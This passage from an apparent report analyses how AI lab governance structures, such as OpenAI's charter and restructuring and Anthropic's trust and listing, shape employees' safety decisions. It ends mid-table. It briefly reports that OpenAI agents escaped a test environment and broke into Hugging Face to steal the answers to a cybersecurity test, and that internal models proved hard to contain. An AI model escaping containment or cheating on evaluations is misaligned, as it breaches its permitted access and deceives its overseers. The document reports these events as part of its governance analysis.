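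If that conclusion is right, becoming a public benefit corporation should change employees' risk decisions very little. Stockholders and staff keep their shares, so they gain as much from a risky launch as before. No study appears to have tested this by comparing how employees of benefit corporations and ordinary companies handle safety problems. Much of the research on workers concerns Certified B Corporations, which have passed a private organization's assessment but are not necessarily benefit corporations in law.

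### OpenAI's Charter and tax filings

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2018 it published a Charter, a statement of principles and not a legal charter. It concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and that it had to work at the cutting edge because advocating for safety and good policy would not be enough.

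The Charter contained an unusually specific promise about when OpenAI would stop competing. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with too little time for safety precautions. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

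An OpenAI engineer could cite this promise more effectively than a general wish to benefit humanity, because it specifies a condition and what should follow. But OpenAI would judge whether the condition had been met, and outsiders had no obvious way to enforce the promise. OpenAI would also have to regard a rival as careful, so two laboratories that each thought the other reckless could both make this promise sincerely and still never stop racing.

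The nonprofit also had to describe its mission in its annual tax filings. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compares the filings for 2016 to 2024 and explains that this description has some legal weight, because the tax authority can use it to judge whether an organization still deserves its exemption.

| Tax year | Main aim | Wording on safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole | Help the world build safe AI technology |
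| 2018–2019 | The same, without an earlier pledge to share plans openly | The same |
| 2020 | The same, without "as a whole" | The same |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | Develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology |
| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely" benefits humanity | The same |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | None |

Until the last filing, OpenAI also described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Gioino (2026) wrote in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that every earlier filing contained the word "safely", but the texts quoted there contain it only from 2022. OpenAI therefore used the word for two years, although it had mentioned safe AI from the start.

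OpenAI, quoted by Gioino, says the "words and approach changed to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity," and its website still describes safety as part of the mission. Ebrahim, a Tufts University management professor who studies nonprofits, sees the change as a signal that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety. He thinks the public will find it hard to hold the boards accountable for a goal that their mission does not mention.

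### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money and capped investors' returns. Microsoft's, for example, could not exceed 100 times its initial investment. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and had no duty to protect its investors. In November 2023 the board removed chief executive Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. During the dispute, a director said that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission.

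By late 2024, investors were making new funding conditional on a more conventional structure. OpenAI first proposed a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would hold a large stake without control. It changed the plan after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. In October 2025 the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director of the new OpenAI Group. The Foundation owned 26% of the shares, Microsoft owned 27%, and current and former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%. OpenAI said the structure lets the mission and commercial success advance together.

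The attorneys general attached conditions, which Fried and Reiter set out:

- On safety and security issues, the Group's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The chair of that committee may not sit on the Group's board.
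- Most of the Group's directors must be independent of management.

These conditions bind the directors much more tightly than Delaware's ordinary balancing rule. They also answer part of Ebrahim's criticism, because the Group's legal charter mentions safety even though its mission does not. For this reason, Jesse Fried argued in Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that losing the word "safely" from the mission would make little difference. Ebrahim's concern about oversight is harder to answer, because all but one of the Foundation's directors initially also sat on the Group's board and so were mostly overseeing themselves.

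The safety clause also allows directors to argue for a quick launch, though not on the grounds that it will make money. They may argue that a delay would deprive people of a useful system or help a more careless rival, since both are claims about benefiting humanity. The committee can halt a release over a failed test only if someone tells it about the test.

If legal form affects risk decisions by determining who profits from risk, removing the cap on investors' returns may have mattered more than removing "safely". Suppose an investor who put in $1 billion could collect at most $100 billion, and a risky strategy has a 10% chance of making the stake worth $500 billion and a 90% chance of making it worthless. The strategy is worth $10 billion on average to the investor with the cap and $50 billion without it. Few companies grow enough for a cap that high to matter, but a company trying to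 build AGI might.

### Anthropic's reason for building

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic as a for-profit company in 2021. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, the company gives its public benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. It calls its legal form consistent with its commitment to safety.

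Anthropic has explained why it builds AI despite worrying about it. In a 2023 statement on safety, it argued that researchers need access to the most capable models to learn how to make such models safe. In the constitution for its AI model, Claude, Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet" and reasons that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

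This is the engineer's argument about the careless rival, applied to a whole company. It depends on whether AI would arrive at nearly the same speed without Anthropic, and whether Anthropic is more careful than its competitors. Fried and Reiter lend it some support by arguing that restraint at one or two companies would achieve little, because others would rush to take the opportunities those companies gave up. But the same reasoning weakens the case for relying on Anthropic's charter, because it gives directors a reason to keep building whenever restraint becomes costly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry.

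### The Trust and the kill switch

Anthropic supplemented the balancing duty with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic writes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted to give directors the accountability and incentives to balance profit and public benefit when decisions could have consequences far beyond the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock that carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that the trustees would start by electing one of five directors, work up to three, and receive advance notice of certain major decisions.

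By 2026 the trustees could elect four of seven directors, but they did not always have a majority in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported in early October that one of the four seats was empty. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by stockholders, with the chief executive able to break a tie. The agreement that governs the Trust was not public at the time.

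Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could also end the Trust and remove its directors. Fried and Reiter call this a kill switch, and think it sensible because of what happened at Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board decided to end sales through its Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed, then gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, against the board's wishes.

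Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, when three of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman lost their seats. They argue that people who answer to nobody can harm both the investors and the mission. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the OpenAI directors may have had motives other than safety. A kill switch also has a drawback, because trustees who know investors can remove them will hesitate to block a profitable launch.

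### What changed when Anthropic listed

Anthropic completed its stock market listing on November 20, 2026, at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). Its seven founders now hold a single share with 50.1% of the general vote, so public investors cannot outvote them if the founders agree. The share lapses if the group holding it has fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports from the final prospectus that the general vote elects three directors and the Trust still elects the other four, one of whom needs extra approval.

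The listing therefore shielded the company from outside investors, but the founders still faced financial temptation. Each owned about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which would still leave each with about $4 billion.

The listing also made it much easier to sue over the balancing duty. Before it, stockholders needed to own 2% of the company to sue, a stake worth about $19 billion at its May 2026 valuation. Now about 24,100 shares are enough at the offering price, and some employees may own that many. Employees who sued would still face a legal test that directors can easily pass.

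Employees also gained voting rights, which a charter rarely provides. Anthropic created a class of stock for non-founder staff that carries votes on certain limited matters but no right to profits. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees' votes could therefore help protect the mission or weaken the Trust, which exists to guard it.

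Employees may not vote to put the mission ahead of profit, because many of them also own ordinary shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), published in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes employees paid in shares as "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than about the mission. Anthropic's employees may differ if the mission attracted them to the company. In either case, the staff hold the vote as a group, and it would not help a single engineer stop an imminent launch.

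## How AI lab employees have acted when mission and risky work conflicted

Employees can overrule the board responsible for an organization's mission even when they have no vote on who runs it. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the directors stepped down and Altman returned. Within five days of the dismissal, the employees had gotten it reversed.

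### The revolt at OpenAI

The signers told the directors that they could not work for people who lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". The directors believed they were protecting the same mission, but they told staff little beyond saying that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board, and they cited no dangerous product or failed test. The employees therefore never faced a clear choice between a safe course and a risky one.

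Employees also had a financial reason to sign the letter threatening to resign. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and many employees could have lost the chance to turn their shares into cash. Threatening to resign carried little risk, because Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone who left.

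Colleagues and managers also pushed employees toward signing. The list grew from about 500 names to more than 700 in roughly a day, so those who had not signed were soon a small minority. A few weeks later, an employee told Business Insider that people had felt pressure to sign. The signers included Mira Murati, whom the board had just appointed interim chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman.

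The mission, money, colleagues and managers all gave employees reasons to sign, so the letter is not evidence of which mattered most. Comparing employees with many shares to those with few would help, but nobody seems to have published that comparison. The episode does show that a charter has limits. The directors had the legal power to put the mission ahead of investors, but they could not use it when the staff disagreed with them about what the mission required.

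### Leaving OpenAI, and staying quiet about it

Several safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team studying how to control AI systems more capable than people, wrote on X in May that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Goldman, 2026). He then joined Anthropic. Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for AGI, left in October. He complained that OpenAI had put increasingly tight limits on what he could publish (Fortune, 2024). He also thought warnings about AI carried less weight when they came from inside the industry.

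Employees who left were not always free to speak. OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred signers from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, refused to sign, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI abandoned the terms after Vox revealed them in May 2024.

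Kokotajlo's refusal is strong evidence that *m*, the discomfort of acting against a mission, can outweigh a very large sum for some people. It doesn't show how common such people are, because the agreement was designed to keep anyone who signed and stayed quiet out of public view.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI labs asked the companies not to retaliate against staff who go public about risks after other channels fail. Eleven of them were current or former OpenAI employees, according to VentureBeat. About half of the 13 withheld their names, including everyone still working at OpenAI (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024).

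Former employees could invoke the mission more openly. In April 2025, nine of them joined more than 20 other experts in a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in OpenAI's restructuring (Goldman, 2025). They argued that the restructuring endangered the company's founding mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. OpenAI later changed its plan, but we can't tell how much the letter contributed.

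### Two resignations in one week

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that researchers working on safety guardrails at OpenAI and Anthropic quit publicly within a week in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that he had often seen, in himself and in the organization, how hard it is to let values govern actions. He did not accuse the company of a specific shortcut.

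Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In the New York Times, she wrote that she expected the first advertisements to follow the company's published principles, but she worried that advertising revenue would later give OpenAI strong reasons to override its own rules.

Sharma described something close to decoupling, while Hitzig's argument resembles the economists' case that pay eventually outweighs a stated value. Both had seen their companies from the inside, so their accounts are better evidence than an outsider's guess. But they were only two people, and neither described a colleague facing a choice like the engineer's.

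### A letter that the bosses signed

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies issued the largest collective statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow such progress deliberately. The letter had 1,134 signers at launch, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324.

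The 2024 and 2026 signers asked for different things, so the rise from 13 signers to more than 1,200 may not show that employees have become much more willing to speak. The 2024 signers wanted their employers to accept criticism, while those in 2026 did not ask any company to slow down at the time (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The 2026 signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, several of its other founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

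An employee takes little risk by signing a statement that the chief executive has also signed, so the letter is weak evidence that staff will resist their managers, though it may be good evidence of what they believe. Leadership is also not the only possible reason more people signed. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test.

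The signers wrote that every company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. Someone who accepts this has a reason to keep doing work they consider dangerous until governments act. But the letter could also make it easier to object. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish common knowledge that the labs might need to coordinate. Some staff may speak up once they see how many others share their worry, like the six engineers who would report a failed test only if they expected most of their team to do so.

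OpenAI did restrain itself that summer, and the immediate cause was the break-in. It deactivated the unreleased research model involved and restricted access to it. Altman said the break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. The mission had been in place for years, but the pause came after an accident that frightened him. By September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was writing that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

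### Leaving Anthropic before the shares vested

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years as a researcher and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that more than 100 million people saw his posts. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that he left two months before his stock options would have vested. Coxon cited competitive pressure as well as safety.

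Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Several other employees endorsed Coxon's concerns.

Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger and worked for a company with the same mission, yet one left and the other stayed. Knowing that an employee believes in the mission is not enough to predict which they will do, because they might stay if they accept Anthropic's argument for building AI or leave if they think the company is adding to the race. The public replies suggest that senior researchers at Anthropic in September could side with a critic without expecting to lose their jobs.

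### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe the violations in more detail.

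The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

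Outsiders cannot judge between the two accounts without seeing what the researchers shared. It would also help to know how OpenAI treats employees who break the same rules for reasons unrelated to safety. Both could be partly true, since a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against employees who have annoyed its managers.

A similar dispute arose earlier, in 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, for sharing a planning document with outside researchers. He said the company told him he would have received only a warning if he had not also written a memo to the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal.

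Whoever is right, only the confidentiality rule, not the mission, had a penalty attached. A researcher who thinks the mission requires telling an outside evaluator more can cite its sentence about benefiting humanity, but the company can still fire the researcher for breaking the confidentiality policy.

The three researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, among others, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They warned that the company's handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". If so, the dismissals raised *b* in the rule for the shortcut, because staying silent now also protects an employee's job. The committee would also be less likely to hear about a problem that should halt a release. But the researchers have a grievance, and nobody has published evidence on whether reports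 of safety problems at OpenAI fell after October.

### Fears about unreleased models

A month later, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer thought the two companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Her sources were more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the companies. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain. Some insiders thought researchers would find a fix, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

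OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson argued that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. For example, the spokesperson said, Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, to allow for more security work. The delay is evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts a cost for caution, but it could also have been motivated by profit, since better security keeps competitors from stealing a valuable product.

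We cannot tell from Mills's sources what share of staff hold these fears, because frightened employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a journalist. The sources' distrust of executives still suggests a poor safety climate. These employees seem to have kept working on the models, or at least Mills did not report that any refused.

In Nolan (2026), *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, three former employees and two other people familiar with the company said that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew past 5,000 employees. Anthropic replied that it had sought "a race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful, and that it remained true to its vision. Both accounts could be right, because Anthropic was describing its aims and the former employees were describing what happened inside the company as it grew.

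### Ordinary days

The public can see resignations and open letters, but not quiet compliance or quiet refusal. Suppose 200 employees at each of two labs come across a doubtful test result in a year, and five at the first lab and 50 at the second let it pass. If two people publicly resign from each lab, newspapers will describe the labs the same way, although the second has ten times as many dangerous decisions.

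No lab appears to have published a survey of how often its staff report, delay or let through safety problems. The best public evidence on their everyday choices is a memoir, *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), in which a former junior employee describes the company from October 2022, when it had about 40 people, to May 2023. He wrote it from memory and warns that it is one person's experience, weighted toward emotional moments.

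Staff talked about the mission constantly. At one lunch, someone said everybody was there because of existential risk, the risk that AI could wipe out humanity. A teammate answered that some were there because the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, the subject changed. When the office served unlimited sushi one evening, a founder posted that it set the wrong tone and that he would prefer rice and beans. These peer norms and leadership signals fit the mission.

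The mission did not shape Vendrov's work as he had hoped. He had expected to help decide how to put the technology to good use, but the company had mostly settled that already and was automating customer support to earn revenue, raise money and train larger models. He also doubted the research plan, but he "swallowed" his doubts because his colleagues were brilliant and managers responded well to criticism. When he told his manager that he was not getting to work on what he believed in, the manager suggested longer hours so that he could do that as well.

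In this story, no one broke a rule or hid a failed test. Vendrov kept quiet partly because he could not win the arguments. This kind of silence may be more common at a company full of articulate believers than at a cynical one, because an employee who feels that something is wrong but cannot explain it will lose a debate to colleagues who have thought about the question for years. The memoir can't show how often such doubts were correct.

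Research on other software workers suggests that silence often has simpler causes. In *It's about power*, David Widder, Derrick Zhen, Laura Dabbish and James Herbsleb (2023) surveyed 115 people who build software and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns they had identified themselves. The concerns included military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance, and ranged from simple bugs to whether an entire industry should exist. Participants usually recognized problems easily, but insecure personal circumstances and their employers' incentives limited what they could do about them. Even relatively powerful engineers often lacked the power to resolve them.

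People who worry about ethics are probably more likely to answer a survey like this, so it cannot show how common the concerns are. It covered workers at nonprofits, contractors and companies outside the technology industry, not specifically AI labs. Still, it weakens the idea that a better mission statement would be enough, because a mission mostly helps people notice that something is wrong, and these workers had already noticed.

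### When cautious people leave

Suppose that 30 of a lab's 100 employees are cautious, meaning that they would hold up a release over an unexplained test failure. If 12 of them resign in protest, the cautious share falls from 30% to about 20% (18 of 88). If the lab picks five employees at random to review each release, the chance that a review has no cautious member rises from about 16% to about 31%.

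| Situation | Cautious employees | All employees | Cautious share | Reviews with no cautious member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone leaves | 30 | 100 | 30% | 16% |
| 12 cautious people leave | 18 | 88 | 20% | 31% |
| The lab then hires 12 people, 4 of them cautious | 22 | 100 | 22% | 28% |
| Nobody leaves, but the lab hires 100 people, 15 of them cautious | 45 | 200 | 22.5% | 28% |

The last row shows that fast hiring can reduce the share of cautious employees about as much as a wave of protest resignations, without attracting press coverage. Anthropic grew from about 40 people to more than 5,000 in roughly four years. Even if 90% of the first 40 had joined out of concern for safety, they would make up less than 1% of the staff today, so the average colleague's beliefs depend mostly on the newer employees. The early staff may still have more influence than their numbers suggest, because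 many of them are now senior.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when an organization declines, the members who care most about quality, and who would have complained most effectively, are often the first to leave. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by that August. He did not know everyone's reasons for leaving, but suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and unprepared for it. He also described a chilling effect on researchers who tried to publish on AGI's risks.

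Resigning in protest can still reduce risk overall. Coxon reached far more people after resigning than he could have as an employee, and public anger may make a reckless release more damaging to the lab responsible. Leike took his expertise to another lab instead of leaving the field. But resignations can also intensify the race between labs. Anthropic exists because seven people left OpenAI. Several former employees told Nolan that the seven left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Their departure removed some of OpenAI's most worried staff and created a rival that it has been racing ever since.

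### What may make a mission stronger at a lab

Labs have some advantages over the engineer's company. Many of their employees joined for the mission. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and many were effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. This kind of selection would give a lab employees whose *m* was already high when they arrived.

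Anthropic's leaders also talk about the mission far more than most employers do. Amodei leads through essays, long internal memos and talks to the whole staff twice a month, according to the Washington Post article summarized in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). This resembles the mission sessions for Khan's health workers, which encouraged staff to do what their boss wanted. Frequent talks by Amodei could therefore just as easily make employees more willing to build whatever he thinks is necessary.

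Top researchers also risk less by disagreeing with their managers, because few people can do their jobs. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an OpenAI investor says that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep such people, whose pay packages have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Employees also claim some credit for OpenAI's support of a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California, but OpenAI attributes its positions to what it sees in its own technology.

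OpenAI employees showed the same independence in their political donations. According to *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026), Brockman opposed Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who supported states' right to regulate AI safety, while the OpenAI employees who donated most gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. Anthropic's employees and executives supported the same side, so their donations don't show whether employees believed in the mission or agreed with their boss. These cases also don't involve stopping a particular model, which would cost the company and its staff much more than a political donation.

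### What may make it weaker

Lab employees own a lot of stock that could lose value if a model is delayed. According to an estimate in Huxiu's *末日布道、地下派对和隐身的老板娘* (2026), an article from a Chinese business news site, Anthropic's stock market listing left about 600 employees with shares worth more than $100 million each, and more than 5,000 with at least $1 million. If canceling a model took 1% off the share price, someone with $100 million would lose $1 million. A night's delay would barely move the price, so owning shares should weaken caution less in small decisions like the engineer's than in large ones, such as whether to release a model.

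Many Anthropic employees may plan to give much of this money away. When the company hired Vendrov, a recruiter asked him to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity, as the founders had done, and he agreed. A pledge reduces the selfish reason to launch but adds an unselfish one. If someone who made this pledge held $30 million in shares, a 1% fall in their value would cost the employee $100,000 and the charities $200,000. An employee might take a risk to fund malaria nets that they would be ashamed to take for a bigger house.

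The same Chinese article puts voluntary turnover at Anthropic at only 1%. People may stay because they believe in the company or because they are waiting for their shares to vest, and the figure doesn't show which. Vesting may also delay protest. Coxon's early departure attracted notice partly because waiting two months would have been easy, and employees who wait spend those two months doing work they object to.

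Competition probably weakens a mission most, because it changes what the mission seems to require. In the July letter, employees of rival labs agreed that no lab can safely slow down alone. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed it, wrote that the world is racing toward a point where AI's ability to create better AI takes off like a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. An employee who believes this may want every lab to stop but keep working, because stopping alone would only give another lab the lead. Such an employee need not be motivated by pay or indifferent to the mission.

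## Turning a mission into rules that govern a risk decision

A lab cannot end the race between companies by itself, but it can change what happens when one of its engineers finds a failed test. The lab partly sets every term in the rule for the shortcut, and it can also choose who decides whether to take it.

### Gain, detection and penalty

In the starting case the shortcut was worth 10 to the engineer. Suppose 6 of that is a share of the launch bonus and 4 is a night's sleep. If the company pays the bonus on a fixed date whether or not the product has launched, *b* falls to 4, which is less than the expected penalty of 6. The shortcut is then no longer worth taking, even for an engineer who doesn't care about the mission. Sheedy's results on fixed pay are consistent with this. Promotion is harder to separate from launches, because managers remember who shipped. Lab employees also own shares,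 which a change to the bonus doesn't affect.

Raising the chance of detection may be cheaper. If the test bench writes every result to a log that the engineer cannot edit and copies it to the release manager, *p* rises from 0.2 to almost 1, and the expected penalty rises from 6 to almost 30. But the employer has to keep the system running. Bradley Staats and colleagues (2017) studied hospital staff whose badges recorded whether they washed their hands. Staff washed more often under monitoring, but after hospitals stopped it they washed less than before it began, so the badges seem to have replaced some of the habit.

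An outside auditor helps only if it has no reason to please the company. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator on an experiment with 473 plants. For a random half, the regulator assigned the auditor, paid the fee from a central fund and sent other staff to repeat some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited polluted less.

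A heavier penalty can backfire, because an engineer who expects punishment for the failure itself has more reason to hide it. American aviation regulators instead reward disclosure. Since 1976, pilots have been able to send confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Before the pandemic, pilots, air traffic controllers and others were sending about 100,000 reports a year. A lab could copy this by excusing anyone who reports a failed test, including one they caused, and punishing only those who conceal one.

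### Permission to stop

Managers influence *s* most by what they accept when someone holds up the work. Oil companies have tried to decide this in advance by granting stop-work authority, which lets any worker halt a job that looks unsafe.

The crew of Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, had that authority on April 20, 2010. That evening a pressure test of the well read 1,400 pounds per square inch, when a sealed well would have read zero. The people in charge accepted a harmless explanation for the reading and carried on. Like the engineer who blames the sensor, they had explained the warning away, so they saw no reason to use their right to stop. The well blew out and 11 people died. Fear may have mattered too. When consultants surveyed the crew a month earlier, 46% thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, according to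 the presidential commission that investigated the disaster.

Since 2013, US rules have required offshore operators to give everyone on board this authority and to protect those who use it. The rules apply to imminent danger, so a similar rule for product safety would need broader wording to cover a defect that might injure a customer next year.

The best figures on how often people use a right to stop come from aviation. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing and try again if the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise unstable at a set height, and many promise not to punish those who do. The Flight Safety Foundation estimates that about 3.5% of approaches are unstable and that crews abandon only about 3% of those, or about one in every 1,000 approaches overall. The foundation found that pilots often thought the limits unrealistic and that airlines seldom followed up when a crew ignored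 them. Nearly all landings from unstable approaches end safely, which makes the limits look too strict.

Those pilots had training, a written rule and clear authority, and stopping would have taken some fuel and a few minutes. An engineer who holds up a launch has more to lose. The title of a 2018 study of stop-work decisions by David Weber and colleagues explains much of the reluctance to stop: "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done."

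Employees need less courage under nuclear rules because nobody has to prove that a plant is dangerous before it shuts down. An American reactor's license sets operating limits, and a plant outside them has a fixed time to correct the problem or shut down. With one emergency diesel generator out of service, that time is commonly 72 hours. The company cannot change the limits without the regulator's approval.

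The regulator can still give way to a plant's owner. In 2001 its staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but the owner bargained for an extra six weeks. Workers then found that acid had eaten a cavity through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The regulator's inspector general concluded that the regulator had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's costs.

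### Hotlines and what deters people from using them

An engineer whose manager blocks a concern needs another way to raise it. Most large companies offer a hotline, but few employees use it. NAVEX, a company that runs such systems, found a median of about 1.6 reports per 100 employees in 2024. At that rate, a firm of 5,000 would get about 80 reports a year. Many of the reports were about how colleagues or managers treat people rather than about safety.

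Most people who report misconduct tell their supervisor. In the 2013 National Business Ethics Survey of American workers, 41% had seen misconduct in the past year. Of those, 63% reported it, and 21% of the people who reported it said they had suffered retaliation. When Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, 85% recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise something important with a boss. They worried about being labeled troublemakers and damaging relationships, and many also expected that speaking up would change nothing.

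Companies are probably mistaken when they treat a low number of internal reports as good news. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) analyzed records from NAVEX and found that companies with more internal reports went on to face fewer lawsuits and pay smaller settlements. A company whose reports were one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending suits and paid 20.4% less to settle them. Well-run companies may both attract reports and avoid suits, so the hotline need not be the cause.

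A hotline is also too slow, because investigations usually take weeks and the engineer's product launches tomorrow. To hear about failed tests in time, a lab needs someone who has the power to delay a release and will answer the phone that evening.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

AI labs have tried to make some of these decisions in advance by writing down what they will do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical, the higher of the framework's two levels, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified suitable safeguards.

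In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned training run. The company's own posts only partly support the conclusion that the threshold stopped it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
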